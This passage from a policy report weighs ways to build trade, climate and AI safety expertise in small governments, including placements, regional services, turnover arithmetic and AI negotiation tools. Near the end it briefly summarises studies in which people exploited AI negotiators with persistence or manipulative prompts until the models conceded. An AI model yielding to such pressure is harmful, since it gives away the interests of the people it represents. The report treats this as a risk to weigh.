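| ICANN fellowship | Up to three funded meetings since 2007 | About $3,348 per fellow | 3 (policy reports) | Moderate | 119 of 813 fellows in positions by 2022 |

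The evidence is strongest for the ODI Fellows and the Bangui advisers because these outsiders wrote the policies or the law themselves, and researchers could trace what they wrote. This kind of help is also the least likely to leave skills in the country. It is much harder to link a training course to a specific clause in a policy or law, so weak evidence for training does not mean that training failed.

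The costs are a poor guide to value for money, because they cover different periods and numbers of countries. Many funders also never said what result they were paying for. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs checked its files on 73 trade projects and found that the main objectives of 70 projects had no target or indicator for results.

### The CDKN review

Mylvaganam, Dodwell and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting climate negotiations*, reviewed 15 support projects for CDKN, the climate network whose staff had scored their own work with progress markers. They drew on a list of more than 40 climate projects and added cases from trade and other environmental talks. They grouped the work under three "drivers of influence":

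- Strengthening delegations, with travel money, training and technical advice.
- Developing strategies, such as clear national positions on the issues under negotiation.
- Shaping the negotiations, by building alliances and influencing the agenda.

Early projects mostly paid for delegates to attend. Later ones put more effort into strategies and alliances, but few tried to influence the agenda. The drivers roughly match the first four rungs of the ladder. None covers applying a rule at home or repeating a success without help, although the reviewers treated lasting capacity as a separate aim. Most projects had no full plan for when the money ended, even where future funding was uncertain.

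The reviewers advised funders to ask delegates what they need, adjust the work as the talks change, and choose advisers whom the delegates trust. They found that projects had more credibility when the recipient countries controlled the budget and the design. They also recommended building support at home. For example, they credited media work in the Marshall Islands with raising the profile of senior officials in the talks.

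Mylvaganam and colleagues found no evidence that one form of support worked better than another. They still advised funders to strengthen delegations first, then develop strategies, then try to shape the talks, because this order seemed logical. CDKN's own scores did not show progress in any fixed order, which is evidence against this advice.

The review was not independent. CDKN had funded six of the 15 projects reviewed and employed three of the seven authors. A member of the Legal Response Initiative, one of the 15, sat on the advisory panel. The review's design advice is sensible, but it is mostly the shared opinion of people who run such projects.

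### How turnover reduces the value of training

Trained officials change jobs, so the number still in a relevant post depends on departures as well as courses. Suppose a programme trains T officials a year, and a share q of all the trained officials leave each year. If S trained officials are in post this year, next year there will be:

(1 − q) × S + T

The number of trained officials, S, stops changing when yearly departures, q × S, equal the number of new trainees, T, so it settles at S = T/q. If training then stops, S × (1 − q)³ officials remain after three years. The figures below are illustrative.

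| Trained each year (T) | Share leaving each year (q) | Trained officials in post | Left three years after training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 10 | About 2 |
| 8 | 40% | 20 | About 4 |
| 4 | 20% | 20 | About 10 |

Doubling the training or halving the turnover would each raise the number of trained people to 20. But after the programme ends, the country with lower turnover keeps more than twice as many of them. A funder may therefore gain more by helping a ministry keep its staff than by adding places on a course.

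Turnover is especially risky for small teams. If each person independently has a 40% chance of leaving each year, the chance that everyone will be gone after three years is about 61% for a team of two and about 9% for a team of ten. Klöck and Castro saw the same fragility in small climate delegations.

None of the programmes in the table has published an annual turnover rate for the officials it trained. Klöck and Castro measured something similar, the share of delegates who had attended the previous meeting, but they plotted the results without giving an average. Their measure also differs from turnover because a delegate can miss a meeting without leaving the job. On average, 13 of the 112 small countries in their study sent nobody to a summit.

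Turnover can be roughly estimated from other figures. Brazil's diplomats change posts every two or three years, which implies that a third to a half move each year. The formula is too optimistic for fixed postings like these, because everyone will have moved on within three years of the last course. ICANN's 2017 survey found 198 of 602 former fellows still involved. That would match a departure rate of about 30% a year if the fellows had joined in ten equal yearly groups and everyone who did not answer had left. The true rate could be higher because the fellowship grew over the decade, or lower because some people who did not answer may still have been involved. The fellows were also mostly volunteers rather than civil servants. High turnover is avoidable, as the long-serving trade team in Mauritius shows.

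Evaluators cannot estimate the lasting effect of even a large training programme without knowing the turnover rate among the people it trained. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, trained around 4,000 people a year in the early 1990s. A 1994 review, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises, found little hard information about the jobs they went on to do. At the turnover rates in the table, the number of UNCTAD trainees still in post could have been 10,000 or 20,000.

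The formula also assumes that people who stay use what they learned. JITAP's evaluators expected many of its roughly 500 trainees to train others, which would have kept T high without further funding. Dutch evaluators visited two of the eight countries and found that the trainees in Tanzania had not used their knowledge or trained anyone, and that an association of trainers in Burkina Faso had never become active.

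### Seven conditions for influence

A narrow subject lets a small team become expert, but that is not enough on its own. Delegates at the Quaker meetings became expert on patents and medicines, but the same Quaker staff made little headway on plant patents. An UNCTAD programme on investment rules was just as narrow and spent $1.8 million, yet the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs could not determine whether its papers and seminars had helped anyone negotiate.

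The UNCTAD programme is a better test of timing. Besides the papers and seminars, its staff hosted two rounds of talks they had not originally planned, and governments left with eight bilateral investment treaties and some tax treaties. The programme had visible results only when governments were ready to sign something, which supports timing help to coincide with negotiations. However, the evaluators suspected that some governments used the meetings to do what they would have done anyway. Nobody has traced a comparable result to the Bangkok climate course, which was also well timed.

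Joining a negotiating group protects small countries from some of the effects of turnover, because other members can take over when one delegate leaves. It has also helped poor countries get text adopted, as in the climate talks and at Doha. But member governments may not examine what the group agrees, as with the Bangui revision, and the text seems to serve a member only if someone in that country has checked it.

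JITAP provides the best evidence for basing a unit in the home country. It spent about $1.5 million each in Burkina Faso and Tanzania, both least developed countries, and set up a committee in each to coordinate trade policy.

| | Burkina Faso | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status and state budget | Yes | No |
| Work of the committee | Met regularly and drafted an overview of negotiating positions | Met rarely, with two of its five sub-committees active |
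| Use in WTO talks | Helped prepare for the 2003 Cancún conference | Helped officials discuss farm trade and services |

At Cancún, Burkina Faso and three other African cotton producers proposed abolishing Western cotton subsidies. Tanzania has more than twice Burkina Faso's population, so population does not explain the difference between the two countries. The committee's budget may not explain it either, because senior officials in Burkina Faso were strongly committed to the cotton campaign, and that commitment could have led to both the funding and the active committee. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs also notes that JITAP did not bring about the country's large delegation or prominent role.

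A country can get the wording it wants into a negotiated text without such a unit, since some of the delegates who gained most from the Quaker meetings had weak links to their governments. The unit probably matters more for using the result and preparing for the next round of negotiations.

Klöck and Castro cite a survey in which two-thirds of island negotiators said that missing some summits affected their negotiating position "a lot". But attending every meeting does not guarantee influence. Togo and Comoros sent delegates to all 54 meetings in Klöck and Castro's data, yet both scored very poorly in Weiler's study of the 2010 Cancún summit, although extreme positions may partly explain their scores. A country can also attend every meeting but send different people each time, so that no delegate builds experience.

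Independence from the provider mainly affects whose interests the support serves. The Advisory Centre can help countries sue its own funders, whereas some of the Bangui advisers stood to gain from the law they helped write. But a conflict of interest does not always stop a country from gaining. European governments paid for much of the climate training and were also parties to the talks, but the LDC Group still pressed for the 1.5°C goal. Those governments came to support the goal, so the conflict was smaller than it would be with a donor that opposed its trainees' aims.

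The leverage countries have independently of capacity-building support best explains who gets text adopted. In both the pandemic talks and the patent campaign, poorer countries did best on issues where they already had bargaining power or public pressure on their side. Mylvaganam and colleagues accept this limit in their framework, which assumes that the projects do not try to change the balance of power between countries.

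However, countries can have leverage without being wealthy. In Weiler's study, vulnerable countries did better than their GDP would predict. Peru won its dispute with the EU over sardines because WTO rules supported its case. Expert help was valuable in such cases because it helped a country use an advantage it already had.

### When the design and the country cannot be separated

Many successful programmes worked with countries that were already active, so the country may explain more of the result than the design does. The ratings in *Aid for Trade?*, on a five-point scale from "poor" to "excellent", illustrate this problem. They also cover the Integrated Framework, a scheme by six international agencies to make trade part of LDCs' development plans.

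| Programme | Countries it mainly served | Effect on people's knowledge | Effect on ability to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quaker meetings | Developing countries already active in the WTO | Good | Good |
| Advisory Centre on WTO Law | Developing countries already active in the WTO | Good | Fair |
| Agency for International Trade Information and Cooperation | Less active countries, including LDCs | Good | Weak |
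| JITAP | Burkina Faso | Weak | Good |
| JITAP | Tanzania | Weak | Weak |
| Integrated Framework | Ethiopia and Yemen | Weak | Poor |

The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs concluded that small Geneva organisations that focused on a single subject were effective, while large programmes in least developed countries were not. It acknowledged that the type of client could also explain the difference. The Geneva organisations answered requests from diplomats who already knew the subject. The large programmes gave a few overworked officials a long list of tasks, including more than 1,000 planned activities under JITAP.

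The Agency for International Trade Information and Cooperation was also a small organisation in Geneva that answered delegates' requests, but most of its clients stayed inactive in the WTO because their delegations remained small. Differences between countries therefore seem to have mattered a great deal, although the agency did not focus on a single subject, which may explain part of the result.

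JITAP offers similar evidence from a single design used in eight countries. Its own evaluators judged that Kenya, which is not a least developed country, had used the programme most effectively, with only half the resources available to the others. Kenya's government used its trade committee to prepare for the Doha conference, much as Burkina Faso's did for Cancún. More money or a better curriculum would not explain Kenya's result.

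The ratings come from the Dutch government, which had a stake in the programmes. It funded all of them, and the chairman of the Advisory Centre's General Assembly was a former Dutch diplomat in Geneva. The ministry nevertheless criticised JITAP and the Integrated Framework in its ratings.

The same problem affects other cases, such as Brazil's internships, which relied on the law firms and disputes that come with a large economy. A funder that chooses eager and capable governments will probably report better results, but those governments need the help least.

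Funders could separate the effect of a programme's design from the effect of the country by offering the same programme to similar countries and starting it later in some of them. None of the evaluators made that comparison, but the second Codex fund's staggered projects would still allow it.

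## Building AI safety expertise in governments with few staff

Some lessons from trade and climate talks apply to AI, but officials working on AI also have more to do at home. AI safety expertise is the ability to assess what AI systems can do, how they can fail or be misused, and which safeguards work. A government with few staff needs it to judge test results, buy and deploy systems, handle incidents and take positions abroad. Of these tasks, only taking positions abroad depends on persuading other governments.

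### What the expertise is for

Judging test results is the most technical task. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of requests for help with fraud. If the testers wrote all the requests in English, that figure is little evidence of how the model behaves in Hausa. An official who can't run the test can still ask which languages it covered. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests in more than 25 African languages and reports that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

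Most small governments will deal with AI companies mainly as customers. Uganda's police, for example, say facial recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists fear the police will use the cameras for political surveillance. Before buying such a system, a ministry has to decide who may use it, how many errors are acceptable and who checks its use. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes minimum international standards for public purchases of AI, covering audits and human oversight. Until governments agree on such standards, a purchase contract is one of the few ways a small state can make demands of a company directly.

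Some AI incidents differ from the hacks that African computer incident response teams already handle. During Kenya's 2022 elections, AI-altered audio clips spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. In Ghana, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments aimed at influencing the presidential election, and OpenAI closed the group's accounts. A government facing a case like this needs an official who knows whom to call at the company and what evidence to keep.

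Taking positions on AI in international talks most resembles the work of trade and climate negotiators. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister told the UN that countries need common rules, testing standards and possibly a new institution for AI (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). Singapore is one of the few small states with its own AI safety institute, so its officials can check whether a proposed standard would work.

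### How AI differs from earlier fields

Knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly. AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles within months, whereas the WTO's patent agreement has changed little since 1995. ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian governments, adopted a guide to AI governance in 2024 and an expanded guide on the risks of generative AI in 2025, according to its *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026). Such rapid change is a reason to prefer permanent services and repeated contact to single courses. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes most current aid projects as temporary and without lasting institutional support, so the countries they serve fall behind the technology. But the skills needed to question a test or write a contract change more slowly than the abilities of the latest models, so a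 course that teaches them should stay useful for longer.

AI companies can also pay far more than ministries. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, explain that companies in richer countries offer salaries and resources that organisations in poorer countries cannot match. They cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad. This gap weakens the case for placements, which give one person a qualification that companies want, and strengthens the case for a shared service, because several countries can together pay a specialist more than one ministry can.

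A few companies and countries own the strongest models and most of the computing power. Camelli and de Mooij report that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no major AI computing hub. *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that even Japan worries about losing access to foreign software. An official who has learned to test advanced models may therefore return to a ministry that has no way to test them. A regional service has a better chance of getting access, because a developer may agree to deal with one office for ten countries but not with ten separate ministries.

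At the climate talks, a small state can threaten to hold up a decision, but many AI forums do not need consensus. The New Delhi summit declaration was open for anyone to sign, and 92 countries had done so by March 2026, according to the South Centre. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationalen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Japan's prime minister called for closer cooperation on AI safety at a meeting in France but did not sign the closing document. Expert support for a single negotiation helps a country less when the others can go ahead without it. Repeat attendance helps more, since specialists in open working groups can gain influence by doing the drafting, as ICANN's volunteers do. When UN members vote, as they did on the Russian draft in November, every state has one vote, which favours countries that have agreed a regional position.

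No treaty or court yet lets a small state bring a case over unsafe AI as WTO members can over trade. An AI version of the Advisory Centre on WTO Law would therefore have no cases to argue, but it could usefully answer governments' legal questions, as the Centre also does. In the meantime, national laws and purchase contracts are the rules a small government can enforce, so it makes sense to devote some of the expert support to those.

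### Placements at AI safety institutes

In a placement, an official works at another country's AI safety institute for six to twelve months, helping design tests or analyse results. Before the official leaves, the home ministry agrees in writing to give them a named post when they return. The guarantee matters because trained interns and fellows in other fields often had no relevant job to go back to.

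The closest examples place people who already work in Britain. According to DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth joined a government team on AI risk part-time and later moved to the AI Safety Institute. Khan helped develop ways of measuring harm from AI. C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* describes another British scheme, which covers salaries of up to £85,000 a year and requires fellows to have a job contract that lasts beyond the placement. Fellows therefore have an employer to return to, though their work there may not use the new skills.

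Meta funded the scheme with a $1 million grant, according to TechInformed's *Whitehall launches 1m AI engineer program*. Its fellows build software for public services, so the risk of influence is fairly small. The conflict of interest would be much more serious if a company paid to train officials to assess its own models.

The most likely failure is that the official leaves the ministry soon after returning. GovAI is a research organisation that trains people in AI governance, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* lists what appear to be its alumni's employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as American and European government bodies. That is a good result for GovAI, but a programme meant to build expertise in a ministry with three staff would fail if its trainees left for such jobs. The ministry could require officials to stay for two years or repay the cost of their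 training, although a company keen to hire them could cover the repayment. The institute might also keep foreign officials away from its most sensitive tests, which would leave them with little to learn.

An early sign of success would be a supplier answering, within six months of the official's return, a question that the official wrote. The funder should delay the placement if, by the planned departure date, the ministry has not named the post the official will return to.

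### A shared regional service

A regional service would employ a few specialists to answer questions from all its member governments. A ministry could send it a developer's test report, a draft contract or the details of an incident and get advice within days. Each government would still need an official who can ask the questions and act on the advice.

South-East Asia has begun to build something similar. ASEAN (2025) published the declaration that created its AI Safety Network on 26 October 2025, and the secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). The network is voluntary (Digital Policy Alert, *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*). Its tasks include pooling expertise, guiding policy and supporting ASEAN's existing committees on AI (CADE, *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network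 to coordinate regional standards and risk management*). These tasks suit a coordinating body, but a ministry that needs a contract checked urgently may find that nobody at the network is responsible for doing so. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, along with an early warning system for AI risks.

Donors are already interested in the ASEAN countries. Japan and ASEAN launched a partnership on AI safety and security on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). A day earlier, Australia's prime minister had given a speech announcing a package that would help develop AI safety standards in the region. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) reports that the speech gave little detail on funding and presented Australia's own planned standards as world-leading.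 Australia's standards may well be good, since they would make companies allow independent evaluations of their models. But a service that relied on Australian money would find it awkward to advise members against them.

Two failures from other fields could recur. The secretariat could commit members to rules that their governments have not examined, as OAPI's secretariat did with patents, or the governments with the fewest staff might hardly use the service. To judge early on whether the service is working, the most useful sign is therefore the number of questions from the smallest ministries. Joint exercises are another useful sign. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries' capacity, gives its top grade for emergency cooperation only to countries with sharing arrangements, joint outputs and practical exercises, and gives a C to those that are only members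 of a cooperation body.

### Expert support and repeat attendance

Expert support for one negotiation would work much like the Quaker meetings on patents. A funder would pay two or three independent experts to advise officials in the months before a fixed date. Possible occasions are the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027 and the UN's review of digital cooperation in September 2027, if governments negotiate a text.

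A large government purchase may be a better place to use scarce expertise than a UN negotiation. It has a deadline, a contract and a supplier that wants the sale, so the ministry has bargaining power that it lacks at the UN. Experts could help it demand test results in local languages, a duty to report incidents and the right to an independent audit. If several ministries used the same clauses, suppliers could not dismiss them as one customer's odd request.

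The experts' knowledge may leave with them. A funder could check for this early by asking the official in charge, without the experts in the room, to explain why each contract clause is there. If the official cannot, the experts have provided a service without building capacity. A signed contract with those clauses would still be a good result, but the government will also need someone who can understand the incident reports that arrive afterwards.

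Mentored repeat attendance means that a funder pays for the same one or two people to attend the same forum for at least three years, with an experienced participant as their mentor and work to do between meetings. IIED's support for new climate negotiators is the closest example. The AI programmes so far mostly pay for a short course or a single trip.

Choosing the forum is the hardest part, because an AI forum can lose importance or close within three years. Technical standards committees are safer than the Global Dialogue or the summits, since they continue for years and give newcomers drafting work. Their work is slow, though, and a ministry with three staff may not see why one of them should spend weeks on it. By the second year, other participants should be asking the official to draft or review something. If the official is still only listening, the funder is probably paying for token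 presence.

### AI tools for small delegations

Delegations can now use AI for some of their research, translation and drafting. Three German ministries and the German aid agency GIZ developed NegotiateCOP, a free website for the 2025 climate summit, which the development ministry (BMZ) describes in *Small delegations, big impact*. The site uses language models to search the documents that countries submit to the UN climate convention. It picks out each country's main demands and "red lines", compares positions, and answers questions. A delegate preparing for talks on adaptation finance could quickly find out which countries want the same thing.

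The site covers only part of a negotiator's work because it relies on what governments have submitted. It has no record of what they offer in closed meetings and little information about countries that submit nothing, which are often small. BMZ, the development ministry of Germany, which is also a party to the talks, says that the site stores no requests or personal information. This is a sensible protection, because a list of a delegation's questions would reveal its priorities.

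Brazil, which hosted COP30, offered a chatbot in more than 50 languages. COP30's *Meet Macaozinho, an AI chatbot specialising in global climate change* says that delegations could use it to follow the texts and find precedents. Language is a serious obstacle for many small delegations. *Diplomacy in the AI Era*, a master's dissertation (Foloppe, 2025), notes that the UN often does not translate draft resolutions or provide interpreters, which puts many diplomats at a disadvantage.

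There is still little evidence that these tools help. GainForest's *Supporting Youth Negotiators at COPs* quotes a young negotiator from Sierra Leone who found its assistant "incredibly helpful", but GainForest built the assistant. Foloppe interviewed diplomats in Geneva and concluded that AI can make missions of five or fewer diplomats more effective if the tools are good, the data are secure and the diplomats have training. But larger delegations have more resources to use the same tools, so the gap could grow. UN Today also warns about unequal access and training.

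*Choose Your Agent* (2026) tested AI help in bargaining by randomly assigning groups to negotiate unaided, with an AI adviser, with an AI coach, or with an AI delegate that could act for them.

| Type of help | Gain over the unaided groups' average score of 0.537 | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 0.006 | 89% |
| Coach | 0.026 | 51% |
| Delegate | 0.084 | 3% |

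The gain with a delegate is about 16%, but it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which raises the p-value from 0.03 to 0.10. Newer models may do better. A higher group score also does not mean that the weakest member did better, which is what matters to a small state.

Using an AI delegate to negotiate also carries risks. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) summarises studies in which people exploited AI negotiators through persistence or manipulative prompts, and the models conceded where a person would have held out. An AI with these weaknesses would be a poor choice for a small state that already fears pressure from its partners.

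AI tools for reading and drafting are safer, but they can invent facts or reproduce biases. Speakers at a 2024 event for young negotiators recommended tools that answer only from documents the user supplies (IISD, *Ai Negotation Tools and Technologies*, 2024). This makes errors easier to trace, but the delegate still has to check the source. Brazilian negotiator Pedro Ivo Ferraz da Silva argued that AI should strengthen diplomacy, not replace it (World Economic Forum, *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, 2025).

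Search tools could be particularly useful in AI governance. A ministry with three officials could not have read all the written submissions to the first Global Dialogue, but one official with a good search tool could have found the 20 that mattered to the country. Such tools make it easier to prepare with few staff, but also more important that those staff know what their government wants.

### A ministry with three posts

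A hypothetical digital ministry has three AI posts, held by an engineer, a lawyer and a policy official. A donor gives it $240,000 over three years, and in the second year the ministry plans to buy a chatbot that gives health advice. All prices below are invented.

| Design | Cost over three years | Staff time away | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year placement for one official | $100,000 | 12 months | Judging test results |
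| Membership of a regional service | $120,000 | Almost none | Test results and incidents |
| Experts for the chatbot contract | $60,000 | Almost none | Buying and deploying |
| Mentored attendance for the policy official | $45,000 | About 3 months | Positions abroad |

The four designs together cost $325,000, so the ministry has to choose. It could spend $200,000 to send the engineer on a placement in the first year and the lawyer in the second, or $225,000 on the other three designs.

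The better choice depends largely on staff turnover. Suppose each official has a 30% chance of leaving each year after returning. By the end of the third year, the engineer has been back for two years and the lawyer for one. The chance that at least one of them is still in post is 1 − (1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7), or about 85%. Two years after the grant ends, it is 1 − (1 − 0.7⁴) × (1 − 0.7³), or about 50%. With annual turnover of 10%, the chance two years after the grant ends would be about 91%.

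At 30%, the ministry should probably choose the regional service, the contract experts and the mentored attendance. A new official could consult the service from the first day, while the placements would leave a 50% chance that nobody with the training remained. The placements would also take the lawyer abroad in the year of the chatbot contract. However, the service costs $40,000 a year, which the ministry would have to pay itself once the grant ended. A donor should ask at the start whether the finance ministry will agree to this.

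At 10%, the placements look better, because the ministry would probably keep its own expertise without paying a yearly fee. It could move the lawyer's placement to the third year so that it doesn't clash with the contract. If there is no regional service, the ministry could combine the engineer's placement with the experts and the mentored attendance for $205,000.

The calculation undervalues placements because it counts everyone who leaves as a complete loss. An official who moves to the health ministry may be more useful there when the chatbot arrives. The calculation also assumes that the regional service is good, which a ministry can check before joining by sending it one real question.

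### The case for spending the money elsewhere

Many governments would rather have computing power or general digital skills than training in AI safety. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, so officials there can reasonably ask why they should learn to assess advanced models before their schools are online. The UN Secretary-General wants $3 billion for a proposed Global Fund for AI, which would aim to give every country a minimum capacity in skills, computing, data and models, according to the South Centre.

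Computing power also contributes to safety, since local researchers need some of it to test models in their own languages, but it costs far more than training staff. If donors filled the fund and divided it equally among the 118 countries that the UN advisory body found outside the main AI governance initiatives, each would receive about $25 million, roughly a hundred times the budget of the imaginary ministry. A grant of $240,000 would add little to a country's computing power, but it could noticeably improve how the ministry spends the $25 million. A government that buys data centres without anyone who can judge the contract is likely to waste much more than the training would have cost.

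The argument for general digital skills is stronger. A ministry that can recruit from a large pool of engineers can replace those who leave, so turnover does less damage. If the ministry cannot fill its three posts, hiring and basic training should come first, because a placement or a regional service needs someone competent in the ministry to work with. But such skills take years to build, and many of the engineers will emigrate too.

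Regional pooling could also go much further than joining a service. If ten ministries each put their whole $240,000 into one office over three years, it would have $800,000 a year, about half of what the Advisory Centre on WTO Law spent in 2002, before allowing for inflation. That could pay for a small team of specialists at salaries no single member could afford. But the office could not decide whether a country should buy the chatbot or sign a declaration. Each government would still need at least one official who understands the advice well enough to reject it.
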